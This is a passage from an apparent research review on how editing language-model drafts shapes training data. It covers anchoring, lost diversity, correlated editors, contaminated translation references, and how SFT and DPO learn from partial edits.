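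| At least 2 from both scorers | 10% | 49 s | 5.70 | 0.65 | 72% |

Drafts cut the experts' time by a factor of six to ten but made the replies more repetitive. Under the strictest filter, the repetition rate was more than double that of replies written without drafts. Tekiroğlu and colleagues found that this filter let through many generic replies, such as "This is not true.", because two people agree more easily that these are suitable. The experts changed only one or two words in ten, so they restored little of the variety. Much of it was therefore lost before they saw the drafts.

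The strictest filter didn't save time either. Finding each reply that passed took about 700 seconds of non-experts' time, which is longer than an expert needed to write one alone.

The comparison with writing alone is the weakest part of the study, because those figures come from an earlier dataset written by about 100 other experts. The same paper also found a repetition rate of 4.83 in replies that non-expert crowd workers wrote from scratch, which was higher than the rate for edited drafts under every filter except the strictest. So a dataset written without drafts can still be repetitive if its writers have little to say.

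### Where the sameness comes from

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, could trace similarities between essays to their source because their software recorded every keystroke. They hired 38 writers to produce 300 short essays on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. For each essay, a writer worked alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, OpenAI's version of GPT-3 trained further on human feedback. Writers working with a model could press a key to see five possible continuations, which they could accept, change or ignore.

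Writers used GPT-3 and InstructGPT about equally, and each model contributed roughly a third of the characters in the essays written with it. But only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike. The researchers summarised each essay as a list of key points and grouped similar points. At one of the similarity cut-offs they tried, 94% of the points were distinct when people wrote alone, 93% with GPT-3 and 88% with InstructGPT. The phrase "keep up with the news" appeared 6 times in the essays written alone and 14 times in those written with InstructGPT.

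The text that people typed themselves was as varied as before. InstructGPT's contributions caused the drop in variety, and its five suggestions were also more alike than GPT-3's (0.20 against 0.11 on a measure of overlapping wording). This is less reassuring about editing, because these writers began with their own sentences and accepted a few of the model's, while an editor begins with a text that is entirely the model's.

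Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, tested a process closer to editing. A chain of contributors planned and wrote each short story, then reviewed and revised it twice. They measured diversity as one minus the average similarity between a story and other stories for the same prompt. Diversity was 0.53 when people did every step and 0.19 when OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo did. However, raters found the model's stories more creative, scoring them 5.10 out of 7 against 4.35 for the human stories.

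Stories were more varied than the model's own both when people did only the revising and when they did only the planning and the model did the rest. Raters found the stories people had planned as creative as the model's, but the ones they had revised less creative. Choosing what a text is about therefore seems to add variety with less loss of creativity than reworking it afterwards.

Some of the variety that revision removes is not worth keeping. In the all-human chains, diversity fell by 0.11 between the first draft and the second revision. One first draft ignored its prompt and described a young man sleeping on a bench. The next person rewrote the scene to fit the prompt, making it an AI's first moments of consciousness, and the story's creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75.

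Dong and Yakura (2026) tested the effects of model suggestions on ideas and wording separately in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. People wrote metaphors and short explanations of them. Some worked alone, some got model suggestions for both parts, and some thought of their own metaphor and got suggestions only for the explanation. Suggested metaphors made the collection of metaphors significantly less varied. People who thought of their own produced metaphors about as varied as those of people working alone, but their explanations became more alike in style.

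*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes a similar split in a much larger study by Sourati and others. Across 880,000 texts, language models left the core content the same but made the writing more uniform. A draft supplies both the idea and the wording, so an editor who only polishes it adds little variety to either.

### Would drafts from several models help?

If drafts from one model make the edited responses similar, a developer could use drafts from several models, though this helps less if the models write alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that different models often give very similar answers to open-ended questions, and that the answers sometimes share long passages.

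Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that this evidence is weaker than it looks. They asked 15 models for 50 metaphors about time each, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river, but time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. They also found that even when two answers to the same prompt expressed different ideas, the pair passed the earlier paper's similarity threshold 20% to 32% of the time. The earlier paper's own pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real, but that paper had no human answers for comparison.

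*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) does include people, and finds most pairs of models more alike than pairs of people. Answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, and answers from different models 0.750. Suppose a developer draws drafts equally from four models. Two drafts for the same prompt then come from the same model a quarter of the time, and their average similarity is

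0.25 × 0.857 + 0.75 × 0.750 ≈ 0.78

Adding more models would bring this closer to 0.75 but never below it. Mixing models recovers some variety, most of it from the first few models.

Varying the instructions to one model also helps, up to a point. Schaeffer and colleagues raised measured diversity by changing the prompt. Dong and Yakura asked three models to write as their real participants, given those people's backgrounds. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75% of the diversity of the people who worked alone. Making the models choose words more randomly closed part of the gap, but the only setting that closed more of it produced text that was about one-seventh gibberish.

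### Five editors, one draft

Editors who all keep a draft's reading of "Tourism marriage" may only be repeating the model's guess. Statisticians express how much independent opinion is left with the effective sample size, the number of fully independent people whose average would be as reliable as that of the actual group:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of editors and r is the correlation that the shared draft causes between their judgements. The formula follows from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent judgements divides the variance by n. When each pair of judgements has a correlation of r, averaging reduces the variance only by the amount above.

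With five editors and r = 0.6, the formula gives 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5 independent editors. Adding more people hardly helps. A hundred editors would count as only about 1.7, and no number of editors can count as more than 1 / r. With r = 0.1, five editors would count as 3.6. These values of r are only illustrations. The real value will differ by trait, and should be low for spelling mistakes that everyone checks and high for stock phrases that nobody notices.

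r should include only the correlation caused by the draft. If five editors all correct a wrong date, they agree because the date is wrong, and their agreement is good evidence.

Taking a majority vote among editors can leave more errors in place than relying on a single editor. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, physicians missed two-thirds of the serious errors on average. If five editors each have a two-thirds chance of missing an error, at least three of them will miss it 79% of the time, and the majority version will keep it. But at least one of the five will catch it 87% of the time. These figures assume that editors miss errors independently, while in practice some errors are hard for everyone. Still, one editor's objection to a draft deserves more attention than the other four editors' failure to object. For *WANLI*, Liu and colleagues instead kept a revision only when both workers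 had made one.

### Agreement that doesn't mean accuracy

Developers often treat agreement between annotators as a sign of good data. Suppose two people answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 90% of the time. If they make their mistakes independently, they agree on 82% of the questions. If all their mistakes come from the same draft, they agree on every question and are still right only 90% of the time.

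Annotators who label the grammar of sentences have long corrected a program's output instead of starting from scratch. In a 1993 study by Marcus and others, two annotators agreed on 92.8% of words when they labelled parts of speech from scratch, and on 96.5% when they corrected a program's labels. Marcus and colleagues concluded that the corrected labels were also better. Berzak, Huang and colleagues concluded the opposite in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016).

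In the study, five trained annotators worked on 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, one person wrote a grammatical analysis from scratch and another corrected it. Two more people corrected the output of two parsers, programs that work out a sentence's grammar. The correctors didn't know whether a person or a program had produced the analysis. The researchers then scored both parsers against each of the three resulting answer keys. The score is the percentage of words that a parser attached to the right word with the right grammatical label.

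| Answer key | Turbo parser's score | RBG parser's score |
|---|---|---|
| Human analysis, corrected | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Turbo parser's output, corrected | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| RBG parser's output, corrected | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The two parsers scored equally well against the human key, but each outscored the other against the key made from its own output. Each also scored higher against the key made from the other's output than against the human key, because the parsers share some tendencies that people don't.

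Judges who didn't know where the answers came from preferred the human key in 57% to 64% of the cases where it differed from a key made by correcting a parser's output. The human key had an advantage because two people had worked on it, and only one on each parser-based key. But the preference was 74% to 85% when the corrector had kept an answer that only one parser gave, and judges were almost evenly split when both parsers gave the same answer. Berzak and colleagues suggest that people could correct the parts on which several parsers agree and annotate the rest from scratch.

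Suggestions from a language model have a similar effect when the right answer is a matter of opinion. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowd workers assign themes to quotes from community discussions, many of them about COVID-19 vaccines. Five people labelled each quote. Some worked alone, and others saw labels a model had suggested.

When people worked without suggestions, a majority of the five chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested, and all five chose 8%. When they saw GPT-4's suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on the screen design, and all five chose 38% when the labels were already highlighted. Seeing suggestions didn't make people faster, but it made them more confident in their answers. The physicians who edited GPT-4's drafts may likewise have agreed more because the drafts steered them toward the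 same choices.

The suggestions also changed the apparent findings. People working alone found 4 quotes in which someone based a vaccine decision on data. With GPT-4's suggestions, they found 19, which would make this one of the most common motives in the discussions.

GPT-4 also looked like a much better annotator when the researchers tested it against labels it had influenced. Its F1 score, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.47 against the majority labels from unassisted annotators and 0.79 against the influenced labels. These figures can't show which labels were more accurate, because there was no independent answer key and people working alone didn't agree much. GPT-4 may have pointed out themes they had missed, but agreement would rise whether its suggestions were good or bad.

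A second model might not have been a very independent check either. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, higher than either model scored against the labels of the people working alone.

### Reference translations that favour one system

Edited text causes a problem when developers use it to compare models. Researchers often score a machine translation by its overlap with a human one, called the reference. If the reference began as one system's draft, that system gets credit for wording the editor left in place.

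This happened at WMT 2020, an annual comparison of translation systems. The organisers had told translation agencies not to use machine translation, but one agency produced its Czech references by editing the output of an online system, labelled ONLINE-B. Kloudová, Bojar and Popel (*Detecting Post-edited References and Their Effect on Human Evaluation*, 2021) became suspicious because ONLINE-B had the highest score for overlap with the references, although people judged it worse than another system, CUNI-DocTransformer. They hired two professionals to translate the same texts, and the agency admitted the editing after the investigation.

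| What the systems were scored on | ONLINE-B | CUNI-DocTransformer |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap (BLEU) with the agency's edited reference | 41.1 | 35.9 |
| Overlap with the first new translation | 31.1 | 36.5 |
| Overlap with the second new translation | 26.4 | 30.2 |
| Human ratings of quality, 0 to 10 | 5.6 | 7.4 |

Using the new translations reversed the ranking, which then agreed with the human ratings. Yet judges gave the edited reference 8.2 out of 10, more than either system. The editor had improved ONLINE-B's output by about 2.5 points but left in some of its mistakes, such as treating "Taco Tuesday" as the name of a restaurant. The edited text could therefore be useful for training a model even though it was misleading for comparing models.

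### Editors who use a model to edit

The Czech references also show that data labelled as human can get much of its wording from a machine. The label usually records whom a developer paid and what it asked them to do. If an editor pastes a draft into a chatbot and returns the result, the revision data will contain the draft, the edited response and the editor's name, but no record of the second model.

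It is hard to say how often people use AI when told not to, because those who do have a reason not to admit it. Li and colleagues' 2026 story-writing study gives an indirect figure. They told participants not to use AI, blocked copying and pasting, logged keystrokes and asked afterwards about AI use. They still dropped 40 of the 467 stories collected, or 9%. Some participants reported using AI, some text appeared without any typing, and several people in different chains wrote about a dragon and a world without pain, which suggested an outside source.

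The 9% includes stories that the researchers dropped only because an earlier contribution in the chain looked suspect, and it leaves out anyone who hid their AI use well, so it isn't an estimate of how many participants used it. Annotation projects with fewer checks and more tedious tasks could have higher rates of AI use, but this study can't show that.

Software has trouble detecting such cases afterwards. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared human writing, text written entirely by models, and human writing edited by models. Measures such as vocabulary variety separated fully generated text from human text with over 90% accuracy in most tests, but were much less effective on model-edited human text. Detectors based on neural networks did better. The study covers drafts that people wrote alone and then polished with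 a model, but not model drafts edited by another model.

Checking how much an editor changed may not help either, since a chatbot can reword a whole draft in seconds. In Li and colleagues' all-model chains, 44% of the changes were paraphrases, while people more often removed or transformed parts of the story. A developer who pays for heavily edited responses could reward the editors who did the least thinking. If many editors use the same chatbot, their responses will share its habits even when they started from different drafts.

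## What does a model learn when it is trained on anchored edits?

How a developer trains on edited responses affects how much of the drafts' influence the model takes on. SFT teaches the model everything in an edited response, including what came from the draft, while wording that the draft and the edited response share has much less effect in preference pairs. Misra and colleagues worked out what each method should achieve when editors improve a draft only part of the way, and tested their conclusions on simulated editors.

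### A theory of partial editing

The theory describes an editor by q(y' | x, y), the probability that the editor returns the response y' when given a prompt x and a draft y. Returning the draft unchanged counts as an edit, with y' equal to y. An editor who ignored drafts would have the same probabilities for every y, while an anchored editor is more likely to return something that resembles the draft.

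Misra and colleagues make two assumptions about this editor. The first is a balance condition:

q(y' | x, y) / q(y | x, y') = π*(y' | x) / π*(y | x)

Here π*(y | x) is the probability that an ideal model would write response y. If the ideal model would write response B three times as often as response A, the editor must be three times as likely to change A into B as to change B into A. Both changes can be rare, because the condition restricts only their ratio.

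The second assumption is that the editor has at least some minimum chance, called gamma, of arriving at the best response from any draft. The best response is the one that the ideal model is most likely to write. Together, the assumptions imply that editing closes at least part of the gap between the drafts and the ideal:

gap after editing ≤ (1 − gamma) × gap before editing

The gap is 0 when two models are equally likely to write any given response, and 1 when they have no responses in common. If gamma is 0.2, editing closes at least a fifth of the gap but may leave the rest.

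A model trained by SFT imitates the edited responses, so it inherits whatever gap remains between them and the ideal responses. The theorem for SFT has two sources of error. One shrinks as the developer collects more data, but the other is proportional to the remaining gap, and more edits of the same kind wouldn't reduce it. SFT can still work well when editors are thorough or the drafts were already close to the ideal.

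The theorem for DPO has no such term. With enough pairs, the trained model approaches the ideal even if each edit is slight. But DPO needs more pairs when the data contain few examples of the kinds of response that the trained model would write.

The second assumption is very hard to meet for long texts. An editor who starts from an arbitrary draft of a 150-word letter has almost no chance of producing one particular letter word for word, so gamma is close to 0 and the inequality guarantees very little. The theory is easier to apply to one trait at a time. Misra and colleagues give an example of an editor who meets both assumptions, but that editor's probabilities don't depend on the draft, so the example has no anchoring.

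Misra and colleagues define the ideal model as the drafting model's distribution, shifted towards responses that editors change less. This also differs from what editors would have written alone. If editors never change a stock phrase, it adds nothing to the amount of editing, so the ideal model uses it as often as the drafting model does.

### One trait, three kinds of editor

This example uses invented numbers and only the balance condition. A model writes 10,000 drafts, and 90% have some trait, such as a closing sentence about friendship. The editors would like the trait in 30% of responses, but they reconsider it in only a quarter of drafts. When they do, they include it 30% of the time, whether or not the draft had it.

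Of the 9,000 drafts with the trait, the editors reconsider 2,250 and remove it from 70% of those, or 1,575. Of the 1,000 drafts without it, they reconsider 250 and add it to 30%, or 75. The trait is then in 9,000 − 1,575 + 75 = 7,500 of the 10,000 edited responses, so a model trained on them by SFT shows it 75% of the time.

DPO starts from the drafting model and adjusts it to fit the editors' choices between the draft and the edited response. It predicts how likely an editor is to prefer the edited response from this score, where a higher score means a stronger preference:

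score = beta × (change in log-probability of the edited response − change in log-probability of the draft)

The changes are measured from the drafting model, and the developer chooses beta. When beta is 1, the trained model fits the data by dividing the drafting model's odds of the trait by the ratio of removals to additions, which is 1,575 to 75, or 21 to 1. The drafting model's odds were 9 to 1 in favour of the trait, so the trained model's odds are 9 to 21. It therefore shows the trait 30% of the time, which is the rate the editors wanted.

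This works because DPO accounts for how common the trait was in the drafts. Drafts with the trait were nine times as common as drafts without it, so editors had nine times as many chances to remove it as to add it. If they reconsidered only one draft in twenty, they would make 315 removals and 15 additions, which is still a ratio of 21 to 1. DPO would again give 30%, while SFT would give 87%.

Now suppose that reading the drafts changes what the editors want, so that they now want the trait in 60% of responses. They still reconsider it in a quarter of drafts, but this time they make 900 removals and 150 additions. SFT gives 82.5%. The editors make six removals for every addition, so DPO divides the odds of 9 to 1 by 6, which gives 9 to 6, or 60%. That matches what the editors want now, but the data don't show that they wanted 30% before they read the drafts.

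| Editors | Trait in drafts | After SFT | After DPO, beta = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want 30%, reconsider a quarter of drafts | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Want 60% after reading drafts, reconsider a quarter | 90% | 82.5% | 60% |
| Never notice the trait | 90% | 90% | No information |

When editors never notice a trait, it is either in both halves of a pair or in neither. The pairs then give DPO no signal to change it, and the trained model will probably keep it at about 90% unless training on other differences happens to change it. Such editors don't meet the theory's second assumption, but most editors are probably like this for at least some traits. Baumler and colleagues' participants almost never removed words such as "guiding" from their letters.

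Preference pairs can therefore make up for editors' lack of effort, but not for a draft changing their idea of good writing or for traits that nobody notices. For example, people recognise em dashes as typical of AI and sometimes remove them, so DPO could make a model use far fewer dashes while using the word "guiding" as often as before.

### When pairs mislead

Even when the cause is lack of effort, the 30% result depends on beta. Misra and colleagues leave beta out of the DPO loss in their proof but set it to 0.1 or 0.5 in their experiments. If beta is 0.5 in the example, the model has to change the odds by a factor of 21 × 21 = 441 to fit the same data, and the trait falls to about 2%. At 0.1, it practically disappears. Training usually stops before a model fits the data perfectly, so a real model might not go that far. Still, a developer who finds that DPO has removed a trait can't conclude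 that editors wanted it gone.

The recovery also depends on editors being as likely to reconsider a missing trait as one that is present. Chen and colleagues' oncologists seldom added an instruction to come in when the draft lacked one, which suggests that this balance condition often fails. When editors overlook omissions, a model trained on their edits learns to include the missing trait less often than they want. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 drafts tell the patient to come in and that physicians think 70% should. If they reconsider a quarter of all drafts, they add the advice to 1,575 and remove it from 75, and DPO trains the model to give it 70% of the time. If they reconsider only one in twenty of the drafts that lack the advice, but still a quarter of those that include it, they add it to 315, and the model learns to give it 32% of the time.

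Small edits can also cause a practical problem. The DPO score depends only on the difference between the changes in the two responses' probabilities, so the model can raise it by making both responses less likely, as long as the draft's probability falls further. When the two texts are nearly identical, it is hard to make one more likely without the other. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people marked spans of a response and a model revised it, and the two versions differed only by small local edits. The researchers therefore tried existing training losses designed for highly similar pairs, as well as DPO.

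### Tests with simulated editors

To test the theory, Misra and colleagues used two tasks, summarising articles and writing emails. The articles came from four domains, each with a list of preferences such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". Llama 3.1 8B wrote 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails without seeing the lists. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, then edited each draft to suit the preferences for its domain.

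A thorough editor applied every preference on the list. A partial editor applied a random selection each time, so any one edited response might be brief but lack bullet points. The researchers trained separate models on the two kinds of edit and tested all of them on 200 new requests with a thorough editor. They used a measure similar to HTER, but divided the number of changes by the length of the model's response. Lower scores are better, and a score above 1 means the editor made more changes than the response had words.

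| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| SFT and DPO losses combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

SFT behaved much as the theory predicts. On summaries, training on thorough edits cut the amount of editing from 0.95 to 0.54, while training on partial edits cut it only from 0.94 to 0.93. The partial-edit result is imprecise, with a spread of 0.19 either way over three training runs. Misra and colleagues also tested with a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, as the editor. The amount of editing then fell from 0.86 to 0.77 for SFT on partial edits, a real improvement but far smaller than the fall from 0.85 to 0.49 with thorough edits.

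DPO was less consistent. It beat SFT on emails, where partial edits did not hurt its results. On summaries with thorough edits, it was worse than no training. On summaries with partial edits, it beat SFT when Qwen played the editor at test time, but not when Llama did (0.78 against 0.77). DPO-trained models tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, so the researchers cut every method's output where it began to repeat. Whatever the cause, the clean recovery in the theory did not hold in all four settings.

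The combined loss was best for summaries by a wide margin, but it hardly improved emails when the edits were partial. Even when trained on thorough edits, the model could apply preferences to the wrong articles. One editor wanted "inquisitive" summaries with foreshadowing and emojis, but the model wrote plain questions and answers. It wrote ordinary prose for another editor who wanted questions and answers.

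Misra and colleagues also tried switching between the trained models as new requests came in, gradually favouring whichever needed the least editing. This was never the best approach on average, but it came within 0.09 of the best in every setting. A developer can do this only while somebody is still editing the output.

These experiments test editors who make only some of the changes they want. The simulated editor picks at random which of its preferences to apply, so every preference appears in some of the edits, and the drafts never change its preferences. A person who never notices a habit in the drafts, or who comes to like it, would produce different data. The measure would miss both cases because it counts only what the editor changes. Misra and colleagues say that a study with human editors should come next.

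### A bias that everyone shares

A shifted ideal is hard to detect because it affects many editors in the same way. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, proved a general version of this for annotators who choose between two responses. In their model, each annotator sees a response's quality plus a personal bias if the response has a certain attribute, such as being long:

perceived quality = true quality + annotator's bias (if the attribute is present)

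An annotator's votes depend only on the total of an answer's value and the annotator's bias. Suppose that two annotators favour long answers over otherwise identical short ones by 0.5 and 1.5 on this scale. Length might be worth nothing, with both annotators biased by those amounts, or it might be worth 1, with the first biased against it by 0.5 and the second biased towards it by 0.5. Both explanations predict the same votes, however many the developer collects. If enough annotators judge the same comparisons, the developer can tell from the votes that the second annotator favours length more than the first, but not how much of their shared preference is bias.

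DPO takes edited responses and drafts in the same form as votes, so the problem should apply to them too. In the 90% example, reading drafts raised the editors' ideal from 30% to 60%, which multiplied the odds of the trait by 3.5. If that happened to every editor, their edits would match those of people who had wanted 60% all along. Comparing editors with one another wouldn't reveal the shift, since they would agree.

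Ferrara and colleagues tested what DPO does with a bias that annotators share. They took existing pairs of responses and ended each response with a signature whose first name signalled a gender and a race. They then simulated 60 annotators who had, on average, a bias of about 1 towards women's names and about 1 towards names associated with Black people. An annotator with a bias of 1 would choose the response with the favoured name about 73% of the time if the responses were otherwise equal.

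| Share of responses signed with | Before DPO | After DPO | After the bias correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman's name, smaller model | 50% | 96% | 55% |
| A Black-associated name, smaller model | 52% | 99% | 61% |
| A woman's name, larger model | 47% | 97% | 49% |
| A Black-associated name, larger model | 52% | 99% | 56% |

DPO turned a moderate preference into a near-certainty. Methods for handling disagreement between annotators helped little with the gender attribute, because the annotators mostly agreed on it. One such method, Group-DRO, removed only 4% to 18% of the shift across the two attributes and models.

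The correction in the last column is bias-adjusted DPO, which estimates a bias for each attribute the developer names and keeps that bias out of the model. By default, it leaves the attribute about as common as it was before DPO. This default suits the signatures because the model started out using each group of names about equally, but it would be a poor choice for a model that overuses a phrase. In the 90% example, the method would treat the editors' removals as a bias against the phrase and tend to leave the phrase near 90%.

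A developer can set a different target, but has to get it from outside the preference data. Ferrara and colleagues suggest estimating the shared bias from a small set of judgements by people known to be unbiased. For edits, texts that the same editors wrote from scratch could serve that purpose. The developer also has to know which attribute to measure, because bias-adjusted DPO doesn't correct any others.

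The right amount of correction is less obvious with real annotators. Ferrara and colleagues used MultiPref, a public dataset of 30,847 votes by 227 people, who tended to choose longer answers. DPO lengthened the smaller model's average response from 289 to 384 tokens and the larger model's from 310 to 378. The correction removed about half of the increase. Longer answers are sometimes better, so nobody knows how much of the increase the correction should have removed.

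The same annotators favoured responses with headings, lists or other formatting about as strongly as they favoured longer responses. Yet DPO barely changed how often either model used formatting, and the change was within the variation between training runs. How strongly people favour a trait therefore does not reliably predict how much training will change that trait in a model.

### The case for text close to the model's own

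Closeness to the draft, treated so far as a drawback, may also make edited responses better training material than responses people write from scratch. SFT changes a model most where the target text is unlikely under the model. A response written by a person can differ from the model's usual output in length, vocabulary, layout and order at once, even if only one of those differences matters to the developer. Learning all of them may disturb abilities the developer wanted to keep. A lightly edited response differs from the model's draft mainly where the editor saw something wrong.

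Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) notes that it can affect reasoning, robustness and safety behaviour, as well as accuracy on particular tasks. The paper finds that mixing pretraining data back into training greatly reduces the problem. Low learning rates also help, but they require many more training steps. A small model that has already used most of its capacity may forget something whatever the developer does, because it can only store new material by overwriting the old.

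Some methods make the training text closer to what the model would write. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites expert answers in the style of the model that will learn from them. The system checks each rewrite and keeps the expert's version if the rewrite no longer does the task. Models trained on the rewritten answers had a lower training loss from the start and forgot less than models trained on the originals. The lower starting loss is partly a direct result of the rewriting, since loss measures how unlikely the text is under the model. The reduced forgetting is better evidence that familiar text is safer to train on.

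*InstructReplay* (2026) found larger effects in training that teaches models new facts. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered scores by at least 28 points on every general benchmark that requires a model to generate its answer. When assistant replies were also replayed during training, no general benchmark fell by more than 3 points on average, and the models learned the new facts about as well. On questions the original model had answered correctly, 69% of responses from the models trained with replay stayed in the range close to the original model's output where failures were rarest, compared with 24% after ordinary fine-tuning.

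*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) proposes a related remedy based on words that the model already finds probable. It cites 2024 work by Ren, Wu and Liu on why models often do better when trained on responses written by a language model.

These results support the mechanism, but none of the methods is human editing. The rewriting agent changes the style of expert answers and tries to keep their content, whereas an anchored editor may keep both the style and the content of the draft. In replay, some examples keep the model close to its old behaviour on general requests while others teach it something new. A single edited response has to do both, and the text that keeps the model stable may contain an error the editor missed.

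Wang and colleagues offer evidence closer to editing. In their system, one model drafts several responses, a second gives feedback, a third edits, and then a reward model picks the best result. They used the chosen responses to train Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, the model that had written the drafts. Its score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, rose from 85.0 to 88.4, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. Training on improved versions of its own drafts evidently worked, but machines did all the editing. Picking the best of 16 unedited responses from the same model scored 88.5, so selection may explain much of the gain.

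Wang and colleagues used the HelpSteer3 edits to train the editing model by SFT, giving it the prompt, the draft and the feedback and asking for the edited response. About 30% of the time, the model returned the draft unchanged, even when the feedback named clear faults. The human editors had not done this. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model learned to copy because SFT scores a response token by token, and the editors had kept most of each draft's tokens, so copying the draft got most of them right.

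A second round of training ended the copying. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs in which a good edit was preferred to either an unchanged draft or an edit that ignored the feedback. They then used reinforcement learning to raise the editing model's scores from the reward model. Performance on Arena Hard rose only from 86.4 to 87.0, which is within the margin of error, so copying had not lowered the score much on that benchmark.

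A model that answers prompts directly has no draft to copy. But if it wrote the drafts, or resembles the model that did, it already assigns their wording high probability, and SFT on lightly edited versions may teach it little beyond what the editors changed. That is an advantage when the rest of the draft was good. Wang and colleagues trained an editing model on the same edits without the feedback. It did better than the version with feedback on easy prompts, but on Arena Hard it scored 84.5, slightly below the 85.0 for the unedited drafts. This suggests that the text of the edits may not be enough to teach a model what was wrong with a difficult answer.

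A model trained by SFT on the short replies that oncologists wrote alone to cancer patients in Chen and colleagues' study would probably become very terse. In the *InstructReplay* experiments, ordinary fine-tuning at least halved the typical length of a model's responses. Training on the edited replies would keep the longer explanations, but those replies seldom told a patient to come in when the draft hadn't. The edited replies would be easier for the model to learn from, partly because they repeat an omission it already makes.

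## Does repeated training on edits make a model's style reinforce itself?

When developers train a model over several rounds, as Meta did with Llama 3, a habit that editors leave in its drafts can return in the next round's drafts. The habit may only persist, or become more common each time.

### Four rounds with GPT-2

The closest experiment is in *Human-in-the-Loop for Data Collection* (Fanton, Bonaldi and colleagues, 2021), which used GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards. It extended Tekiroğlu and colleagues' work on replies to hateful posts by feeding the edited replies back to the model. Twenty experts from two charities wrote the first 880 pairs of a hateful message and a calm reply. The researchers trained GPT-2 on these pairs and had it write new ones. Three interns with two weeks' training accepted, edited or discarded each new pair until they had about 500. The researchers then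 trained GPT-2 afresh on everything collected so far and repeated the process.

After four rounds they had 3,000 pairs. They then tried four ways of fixing the problems that had appeared, each starting from those pairs. The last column gives the range across the four variants. Rising repetition and falling novelty both mean less variety.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Four variants of a fifth round |
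|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted untouched | 1.5% | 1.9% | 5.7% | 10.9% | 3.3% to 6.4% |
| Accepted after editing | 35.8% | 34.0% | 47.1% | 50.1% | 53.1% to 66.2% |
| Discarded | 62.7% | 64.1% | 47.3% | 39.0% | 29.6% to 41.8% |
| HTER of edited pairs | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.35 to 0.39 |
| Repetition rate | 3.8 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 5.5 to 6.0 |
| Novelty | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.73 to 0.76 |
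| Imbalance between topics | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 2.1 to 3.1 |

The loop became more efficient, since reviewers discarded fewer pairs and changed less in the ones they kept. But the pairs also grew more alike. The imbalance between topics rose from 2.2 in the experts' pairs to 4.5 by the fourth round. More than half of that round's pairs were about Muslims, while Jews, migrants and disabled people came up less and less. The reviewers judged one pair at a time, so they accepted sound replies about Muslims even when the dataset already held hundreds of such replies.

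The new pairs seem to have converged on each other more than on the experts' examples. Novelty fell only from 0.82 to 0.80 when measured against the experts' 880 pairs alone, but from 0.82 to 0.76 when measured against the previous round. The pairs that reviewers accepted without edits also added the least. They were shorter, at about 31 tokens against 37, and the reviewers called them somewhat stereotypical, citing "It's unfair to say this about an entire religion" as an example.

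The reviewers had little chance to restore variety because their instructions asked for minimal changes. In the first round, 10.4% of the words were new to the dataset and came from reviewers, while 18.9% were new and came from GPT-2. By the fourth round, these shares had fallen to 3.3% and 5.3%. GPT-2 supplied more new words than the reviewers in every round. The loop could also spread words that reviewers added. They introduced "peace" in the first round, and it appeared in the data on Muslims first and in the data on Jews two rounds later.

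GPT-2 wrote both the hateful messages and the replies. The repetition rate rose from 6.5 to 15.6 for the messages and from 2.4 to 5.7 for the replies. The replies are the better guide to most revision data, where users write the prompts.

We can't tell from the experiment how much of the sameness came from the drafts, because nobody kept writing pairs from scratch alongside the loop. Experts writing without drafts might also have begun to repeat themselves after a few thousand replies about the same few groups. The edits may have shrunk because GPT-2's drafts improved as its training data grew, as Fanton and colleagues conclude, or because the same three people reviewed pairs for months and became more used to the model's replies or less strict. An independent ranking of first-round and fourth-round pairs would have helped to settle this.

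In each of the four repairs, the researchers added something from outside the loop. One variant of GPT-2 responded to offensive statements from an existing collection of social media posts. The researchers first trained another on 128,178 pairs of opposing arguments from Kialo, a debating website. A third, with no outside text, learned to write about a topic the researchers named, and the fourth combined all three approaches. Repetition fell from 8.0 to between 5.5 and 6.0, and the average imbalance returned to 2.3. Reviewers accepted more pairs overall but had to edit more of them.

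Outside material wasn't the only cause of the drop in repetition. The variant without outside material also brought repetition down, to 6.0, and the researchers changed two other things in every variant. They steered the model towards each topic in turn, and they showed reviewers only the first five pairs of each batch it generated. Each variant also ran for a single round, so the repetition might have returned in later rounds.

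### What anchoring does by itself

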